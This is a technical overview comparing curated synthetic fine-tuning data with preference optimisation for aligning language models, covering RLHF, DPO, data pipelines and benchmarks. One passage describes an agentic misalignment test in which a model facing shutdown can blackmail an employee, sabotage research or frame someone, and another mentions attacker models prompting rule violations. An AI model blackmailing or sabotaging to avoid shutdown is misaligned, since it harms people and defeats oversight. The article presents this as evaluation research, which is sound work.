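# Curated synthetic data versus preference optimisation for aligning language models

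## What are the two routes, and how do they differ?

A large language model begins as a text predictor. Its developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters until it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in the text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation doesn't necessarily help the person who typed the passage. Given a question, the model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an "objective mismatch": developers can compute how well a model predicts text, but users often want something nobody can write down as a formula, such as, in their example, something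 funny.

Post-training covers all the training after this point that shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is for alignment, which here means getting the model to act as its developers and users intend. One of the two main routes is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer collects good answers and trains the model to make them more probable. The other is preference optimisation, in which the developer collects judgements that one answer is better than another and trains the model towards the better ones. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as imitation, because the model copies behaviour that people like without anyone having to say why they like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference optimisation, developers instead try to recover the standard behind people's judgements and then optimise the model for it.

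Developers have mostly used the two routes in sequence. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It used SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of answers, then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2026 the recipe had changed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how a developer now trains many specialist models and merges them into one by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and the specialists grade them token by token.

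The idea that SFT alone might be enough is not new. In 2023, the LIMA experiment produced a fair chat model from about a thousand hand-picked examples, but good examples were expensive when people had to write them. Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, in an online textbook on RLHF, concludes that machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. The chapter's conclusion about preference data is more cautious, because academic work finds synthetic judgements about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

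### Training on examples

SFT minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs. The answer has $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to the example's next token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training changes the model most where the example differs from what the model would have written.

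This is the same loss that produces the base model, applied to different text. It has no term for bad answers, so any judgement about quality has to be made earlier, when the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ are chosen. In prompt-driven curation, language models make that choice. A developer instructs them to write examples and select among them, then trains the target model without a preference loss.

### Training on comparisons

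Preference optimisation needs a way to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when $r_1$ is higher by 1, and 95% when $r_1$ is higher by 3.

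Nobody can observe $r$, so the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over a set of comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in each pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose rankings were in the training data about 72% of the time.

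RLHF then trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of prompts without answers, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being trained generates the answers. The term on the left is the average reward for those answers. In the term on the right, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the one produced by SFT, and $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength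 of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers fairly similar to those in its training data, and without a constraint the trained model will drift towards odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work here because sampling a token is a discrete step, so developers optimise this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

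Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 2.7; with $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies them by about 22,000. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, to give the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only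 the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big)\Big],\qquad g_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\ \text{ for } i=w,l$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The log-ratio $g_w$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model, and $g_l$ does the same for the rejected one. Each log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as the model's implicit reward for that answer. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability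 of $y_w$ by 2 and lowers that of $y_l$ by 3, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

The gradient raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### Four choices inside each route

In practice, a developer who says "we only used SFT" or "we used preference optimisation" has made several choices besides the loss. Song's (2026) survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, separates how candidate answers are written, how they are judged, and what form the judgement takes when it reaches the optimiser (a score, a pair or a ranking). To compare curation with preference optimisation, it helps to ask who writes the answers, who selects or judges them, which loss the developer uses, and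 whether the data is fixed or fresh.

People often confuse two distinctions from reinforcement learning, on-policy versus off-policy data and online versus offline training. Data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when a person or another model wrote them. Training is online when it keeps collecting fresh answers from the model as it changes, and offline when it uses a fixed dataset. On-policy data and online training usually go together, but not always. In the basic DPO recipe, the developer samples pairs of answers from the reference model, collects human labels for them, and trains on the resulting fixed set. This training is offline, but the pairs are on-policy at the first step, when the model and its reference are still identical, and a little less so after every update.

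Many developers skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset generated by other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, to bring it closer to the models that produced the data. Online training avoids the drift and usually gives a better model, but it requires generating and judging answers throughout the run.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who selects or judges them | Loss or objective | Data |
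|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered data | Usually a teacher model; sometimes people or the model itself | A rule, a prompted judge or a reward model keeps the good ones | SFT loss | Fixed |
| Offline DPO | The reference model, or other models via a public dataset | People, a prompted judge or a reward model mark the better of two | DPO loss | Fixed |
| Online DPO | The model in training | A prompted judge or a reward model marks each new pair | DPO loss | Fresh |
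| RLHF | The model in training | A reward model fitted to preference judgements | Expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL | Fresh |

These are the common combinations, but there are others. For example, a developer can sample several answers from the current model, keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-n selection), fine-tune on it with the plain SFT loss, and repeat with the new model. The loss makes this a form of SFT, but the current model generates new data each round, and a scorer trained on preferences selects from it.

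The same thing happens with fixed data. For *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 30,000 expert-level instructions by having OpenAI's GPT-4o play a different specialist for each one. They then generated several answers per instruction and scored them all with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. They kept the highest-scoring answer for SFT and paired it with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. Both datasets therefore came from the same scored answers and differed only in whether they included the lowest-scoring one.

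Yin and colleagues report the first of these as "SFT only", which describes the model they trained but not the whole pipeline, because the selector was itself a product of preference training. The claim that curated data can align a model "alone" can therefore be weak, meaning that the trained model gets no preference training of its own, or strong, meaning that no component of the pipeline had any. PiKa is evidence about the weak claim only. A pipeline's reliance on preference training is easy to overlook. Even for InstructGPT's purely supervised models, which served as the baseline for RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to decide which version to keep.

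### How researchers measure the result

Most comparisons of chat quality report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to judge, but nearly everyone since has used a language model because it is cheaper.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions that represent what users typed into an early chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. The length of the answers can distort the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise,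 the win rate fell to 22.9%.

To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

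Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled 500 from the highest-rated topics. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. It first works out its own answer, then grades the pair on a five-point scale, once in each order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The standard score does not control for length, but an optional style control adjusts for length and formatting. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its standard score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Li and colleagues also found that the GPT-4 Turbo judge ranked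 OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower.

A win rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. Yin and colleagues kept AlpacaEval's baseline but used GPT-4o as their main judge, and their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got a length-controlled win rate of 32.8%. It got 29.0% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 19.3% with GPT-5. The three models scored by all three judges stayed in the same order on this measure. So win rates are probably fairly safe to compare within one experiment, but across papers only if the judge and the baseline match.

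Neither benchmark measures much of what a model does when it can act. The agentic misalignment test does this with staged scenarios, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study Anthropic's Claude models. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve a particular goal. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let the shutdown go ahead. Other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option, so lower is better, and no baseline model is needed.

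A test needs to differ from the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios built like the test they used, its score improved but its behaviour on a separate, broader audit did not. A low rate of misbehaviour is much better evidence of good behaviour in general when the model has never been trained on anything similar to the test.

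## How is alignment data made by prompting, and where does the judgement in it come from?

An SFT example consists of a request and an answer. A developer can generate both by prompting a model, but the requests tend to be repetitive and easy, and the answers tend to be no better than what the model produces by default.

### Writing the requests

An early solution was to grow a large set of tasks from a small one. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. A script drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and used them as examples in a prompt. GPT-3, still a base model at that point, then wrote similar new instructions. Those that passed a few filters joined the pool, and the process repeated.

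Wang and colleagues then prompted GPT-3 to write an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks, the inputs tended to favour one label. When asked for a sentence to test a grammar checker, for example, GPT-3 nearly always wrote a grammatical one. For these tasks, the researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

The result was 52,445 instructions with about 82,000 worked examples, and many of the examples were wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and only 54% of the examples had no faults. Training GPT-3 on its own output still raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before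 this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which a model can pick up even from faulty examples.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, worked in the opposite direction, from answers to instructions. The web contains plenty of text that would make a good answer but has no matching question. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on a small seed set, then used it to write an instruction for each web document and select the best of the resulting pairs. They trained a stronger model on the selected pairs and repeated the process once.

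*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seeds. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. *Magpie* gives Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's chat model, only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model is still a text predictor, so it continues with what usually follows that marker, which is a user's question, and stops when it produces the token that ends the turn. A script then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the same model answers the question.

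The method works even on models that were trained to predict only the assistant's words, not the user's. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models retain an implicit memory of the requests in their alignment data. Adding a line of instructions at the start can steer the questions towards a subject such as mathematics or a language such as Chinese. The method is also very cheap. Generating 3 million question-answer pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama cost about 12 cents per thousand, and generating a million with the 70-billion-parameter Llama cost about $1.10 per thousand.

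Magpie's requests are a fair sample of ordinary use. Over half of the requests to the larger model were for information, and most were easy. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of Magpie's requests from 1 to 10, the average was 2.65. A typical request is for a poem about the beauty of the ocean.

PiKa was an attempt to get harder questions by having GPT-4o play a different specialist for each one. Yin and colleagues sampled the personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of character descriptions that other researchers had extracted automatically from web text. One question is about how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, and also covers food import bans and the risk of a run on the banks. GPT-4o rated the average difficulty at 7.39. It was rating its own questions, which is a little worrying, but Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, also rated PiKa's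 questions much harder, at 6.45 against 3.17.

The personas mattered for variety as much as for difficulty. Without them, the average difficulty fell to 3.11 and GPT-4o kept writing almost the same question. The average distance in meaning between each question and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.497 to 0.023.

### Writing the answers

The simplest way to get an answer is to send the question to a teacher model and keep whatever it returns. Magpie's basic version does this. A developer can get a better answer than the teacher's default by adding an instruction when sampling the answer and removing that instruction before training.

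Suppose the hidden instruction is $c$. The teacher $\pi_T$ sees $c$ and the request $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The developer then trains the model $\pi_\theta$ on the pair $(x, y)$, without $c$. As Lambert explains for distillation in general, training on samples from a fixed teacher amounts to minimising a KL divergence from the teacher to the student, which in this case is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

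The minimum is zero, reached when the student answers the bare request exactly as the teacher answers it with the instruction. The student never sees $c$, so it can reach this minimum only if training builds the effect of $c$ into its parameters.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this with a base model as its own teacher. Their $c$ contained 16 written principles and five worked examples. In each example, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply. In one, the user asks who is president in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The base model, LLaMA-65b, copied this pattern for thousands of new requests, which it had also written. Sun and colleagues then deleted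 the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the remaining requests and answers.

This removed more than 1,700 tokens of prompt from every later request. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model also did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted model that had written its training data. Its answers were too short, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure with a hidden instruction to be thorough. The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human writing.

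Another way to overcome the default is to let the model answer badly and then have it correct itself. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI*, their method for making models less harmful. They took prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into bad behaviour and gave them to a model trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A fixed prompt then asks the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A second fixed prompt asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the idea.

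Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle several times per prompt, drawing a principle at random from a short list (the "constitution") for each round. They then fine-tuned a base model on the original prompts and the final rewrites, leaving out the drafts and criticisms, just as Sun and colleagues left out the hidden instruction. Rewrites that followed a criticism were less harmful than rewrites the model produced directly. Because each round uses only one principle, the list can be as long as the developer likes, whereas Sun and colleagues had to fit every principle into a single prompt.

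A modern model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, is much longer than either list. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around OpenAI's specification. The pipeline tags each rule by topic, by the stage of the conversation it governs, and by whether it encourages or forbids something. It then draws 8 to 13 rules, spread across topics and stages, and ranks them so that the higher-ranked rule wins when two conflict. The resulting specification is short enough to fit in a prompt.

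In the next part, a planner model takes a harmless seed request, such as a teacher's request for a story about a magical forest, and plans how it could lead to a broken rule. An attacker model writes the message, a defender model answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer breaks the specification. They have up to five attempts. If an answer breaks the specification, it becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The target model then writes the preferred answer by responding to the same message with the specification in its prompt, which is the hidden-instruction technique again.

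This method only works if the defender sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-5.2 made too few to be useful, so Wang and colleagues used a model from the Chinese GLM family that was easier to catch in a mistake. Each miniature specification yielded 277 to 720 pairs, at about four cents a pair.

SpecAlign turns detailed written rules into pairs of compliant and violating answers. It is a preference optimisation method, since it trains on these pairs with a mixture of DPO and SFT. Training with SFT alone gave the weakest compliance, but the SFT examples were general-purpose tasks unrelated to the specification, so this result does not show how well the compliant answers would work without the violating ones. Developers also use specifications for plain SFT. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on answers that apply a written constitution to difficult questions.

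### Choosing what to keep

Generating text now takes so little compute that a developer can discard most of what a model writes. Xu and colleagues, for example, generated millions of examples and kept 300,000 in each filtered dataset.

Duplicates are the easiest thing to remove. Self-Instruct uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and rejects an instruction that scores 0.7 or more against anything in the pool. If the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", Self-Instruct rejects "Write a short poem about the sea", which shares six words with it in order and scores 0.92. But it keeps "Compose verses on the ocean", which asks for the same thing and scores only 0.18.

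Magpie instead uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. For each instruction $I_i$ with embedding $e(I_i)$, it finds the distance to the nearest neighbour:

$$\mathrm{MND}(I_i)=\min_{j\neq i}\;\lVert e(I_i)-e(I_j)\rVert_2$$

A distance near zero means that another instruction has almost the same meaning. PiKa's 0.023 without personas is the average of this distance over the dataset. Removing repetition also helps protect a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Lambert notes that if this output is unfiltered, the model loses rare facts and styles and its small mistakes grow, and that removing duplicates, filtering for quality, using several teachers and including some human data largely prevent this.

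The next filters rely on a model's judgement. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct label every request for quality, from "very poor" to "excellent", and for difficulty, from "very easy" to "very hard". For the smaller Llama's data, they kept only requests of at least good quality and medium difficulty. PiKa uses a pass/fail check that requires a question to be challenging, safe and informative. Song describes research in which judges of this kind favoured models from their own family, with a judge from a different family as the remedy. PiKa doesn't use this remedy for its questions, which GPT-4o both writes and rates.

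Best-of-n selection keeps the answer with the highest reward. PiKa's scorer is an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. In a check on 5,000 questions with five answers each, it chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The scorer therefore favours longer answers, but only slightly, since the winning answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

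Magpie's filters use a reward model too, but as a threshold. One version discards answers below a fixed score, to remove refusals and repetitive text. Another keeps an answer only if it scores higher than the base model's own answer to the same question. Most versions then keep the 300,000 longest answers that remain. Selecting by length is also a judgement about quality, and it favours the dataset because its value depends on judges that like long answers.

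### One request from start to finish

The table follows an invented request through a pipeline that combines PiKa's personas, pass/fail check and best-of-n selection with a hidden instruction and one round of criticism.

| Step | Text at this step |
|---|---|
| Persona | A hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions for older patients |
| Request | My father is 81 and takes warfarin. His dentist has just prescribed a week of metronidazole. He feels fine, so is there anything he should do differently? |
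| Duplicate check | Nearest question so far: "Can I drink alcohol while taking antibiotics?" Distance 0.61. Keep. |
| Pass/fail judge | Challenging, safe and informative. Pass. |
| Hidden instruction | Write for a worried relative. Give the reason, then say what to do today. |
| Draft | Metronidazole makes warfarin stronger, so he could bleed. He should leave out the antibiotic until he next sees the dentist. |
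| Criticism | The answer tells him to stop a prescribed drug on his own, and the infection could spread. |
| Rewrite | Metronidazole makes warfarin stronger, so he could bleed even if he feels fine now. He shouldn't stop or change either drug on his own. Ring the dentist and his warfarin clinic today. They may choose another antibiotic or arrange an early blood test. |
| Reward model | This answer scores 4.6. Three others, made in the same way, score 3.1, 2.7 and 1.9. Keep this one. |
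| Training example | The request and the rewrite, with nothing else |

Judgement enters this pipeline in several forms. The hidden instruction and the principle behind the criticism are in plain English, so anybody can read and dispute them. The teacher model supplies the knowledge that stopping an antibiotic is risky and the sense that this is the fault worth mentioning. The reward model supplies a score without a reason. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.5 points over the runner-up means that people would prefer the winning answer about 82% of the time. None of this is visible in the final training example, so a developer who downloads the dataset can't tell how much preference training went into it.

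### Tracing the preference training

PiKa's 30,000 "SFT only" examples draw on millions of preference comparisons. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had aligned with human preferences, wrote the questions and answers, and PiKa's reward model was also trained on preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the reward model's developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked the quality of some pairs, and language models, under human guidance, extended those judgements to the rest.

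In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of scorer. When they replaced the scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2, with another reward model, the trained model's length-controlled win rate hardly changed. When they replaced the teacher, GPT-4o, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and kept the questions equally hard, the rated quality of the answers fell from 9.57 to 7.01 out of 10, and the win rate fell by more than half. The experiments don't show how much scoring itself adds, because both scorers had learned from preferences.

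The weak sense of "alone" concerns only the trained model, while the strong sense also covers every model that wrote, judged or scored the data, and the models those learned from, however far back. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on answers from a preference-trained chatbot, then uses the new model as a teacher. The new teacher has had no preference training, but it learned what a good answer looks like from a model that had. Sun and colleagues made this point about Alpaca and Vicuna, two open chat models from 2023 that "indirectly inherit" the human supervision behind the OpenAI models they learned from.

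| Pipeline | What supplies the judgement of "good" | Weak sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct with GPT-3 | Hand-written seed tasks and simple filters | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction backtranslation | Human web text, a seed set and the model's own selection | Yes | Yes |
| Principle-driven self-alignment | 16 written principles and five worked examples | Yes | Yes |
| Alpaca | The teacher's preference training | Yes | No |
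| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | Written principles, applied by a preference-trained model | Yes | No |
| Magpie, unfiltered | The teacher's preference training | Yes | No |
| Magpie, filtered | The same, plus a judge model and usually a reward model | Yes | No |
| PiKa, SFT version | The teacher's preference training, a pass/fail judge and a reward model | Yes | No |
| SpecAlign | A written specification, applied by judge models | No | No |

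Alpaca used the Self-Instruct recipe but replaced plain GPT-3, the model that writes the data, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. That change alone means Alpaca no longer qualifies in the strong sense. The table therefore describes particular pipelines rather than the techniques in them. Any of these techniques can be run with a preference-trained model, and most could probably be run without one, with some loss of quality.

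Constitutional AI is the hardest method to classify. Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, the quality they were trying to teach, but the model that drafted, criticised and rewrote the answers had been trained with RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness. Sun and colleagues argue that self-criticism requires a model trained this way. Bai and colleagues describe the requirement more loosely, as any model that can follow instructions, so a model with only supervised training might be enough. They also found that base models already had some judgement. They asked base models to choose the better answer in each of 438 pairs, posed as multiple-choice questions. The trend with size suggested that models somewhat larger than their biggest, which had 52 billion parameters, would match a preference model trained on human feedback.

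A method can do without outside help and still not meet even the weak sense, let alone the strong one. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, for example, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a chat model write its own prompts from personas, write two answers to each, and pick the better one. They used no outside teacher, reward model or human label. But the model they started with, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, had already been through preference training, and they then trained it on its own choices with a preference loss.

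The three pipelines that meet the strong sense date from 2022 and 2023, and their base models were weak by the standards of 2026. Sun and colleagues reported that their model beat text-davinci-003 on some benchmarks, a respectable result but one that is easy to match today. Since then, most developers have had good chat models to use as teachers and little reason to avoid them. It has probably also become harder to test whether a pipeline meets the strong sense, because recent web text contains many answers by preference-trained chatbots, and a base model trained on it may learn some of their behaviour before anybody prompts it for data.

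## Why might selecting good data do the work of preference optimisation?

The case for curated data rests on four premises:

1. The base model can already produce good answers, at least some of the time.
2. Post-training mainly changes which of its possible answers a model gives.
3. A filter can tell the good answers from the bad ones.
4. Training the model to imitate the good answers is therefore enough.

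If all four claims hold, a preference loss adds nothing, because the comparison has already happened during filtering. Researchers have tested the claims about what base models can do and what post-training changes, while the step from filtering to imitation is mostly mathematical.

### How much does post-training add?

The first two premises together resemble the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

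Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 themselves, took 50 from a collection of language tasks, and drew the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The questions varied widely, but the answers kept to one style. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 and 43% of the time against GPT-4. Both figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright on 57% of prompts.

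In side experiments with a smaller LLaMA model, removing the quality filter from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by about half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve it. LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included only 13 examples of harmful requests. It answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but it recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog.

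Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while the factual content usually matched. Lin and colleagues then put three worked examples and some general instructions in a base model's prompt. With strong base models, this prompting matched or beat some chat models trained with SFT or RLHF.

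The percentages understate the change. The base model was always given the chat model's own words to continue, so those words had already steered it towards a similar answer. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 places where the base model would probably have produced a different token, and a single word such as "cannot" can determine whether a model helps with a dangerous request.

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths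 problems. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time and the maths version's only 0.24% of the time. The judge seems to have rewarded the chatbot style even when the sums were wrong. LIMA's own main results are also win rates, so they could mask poor reasoning in the same way.

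In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) called knowledge superficial if a base model could gain it by retraining only its final layer. Such knowledge was enough to make the model safer and less toxic on their benchmarks, but it left a gap in maths and truthfulness.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to draw the line at the final layer. They ask instead how much information it takes to bring a model up to a given score:

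$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model with parameters $\theta$. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of new parameters. The complexity $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. Nobody can compute this minimum, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it.

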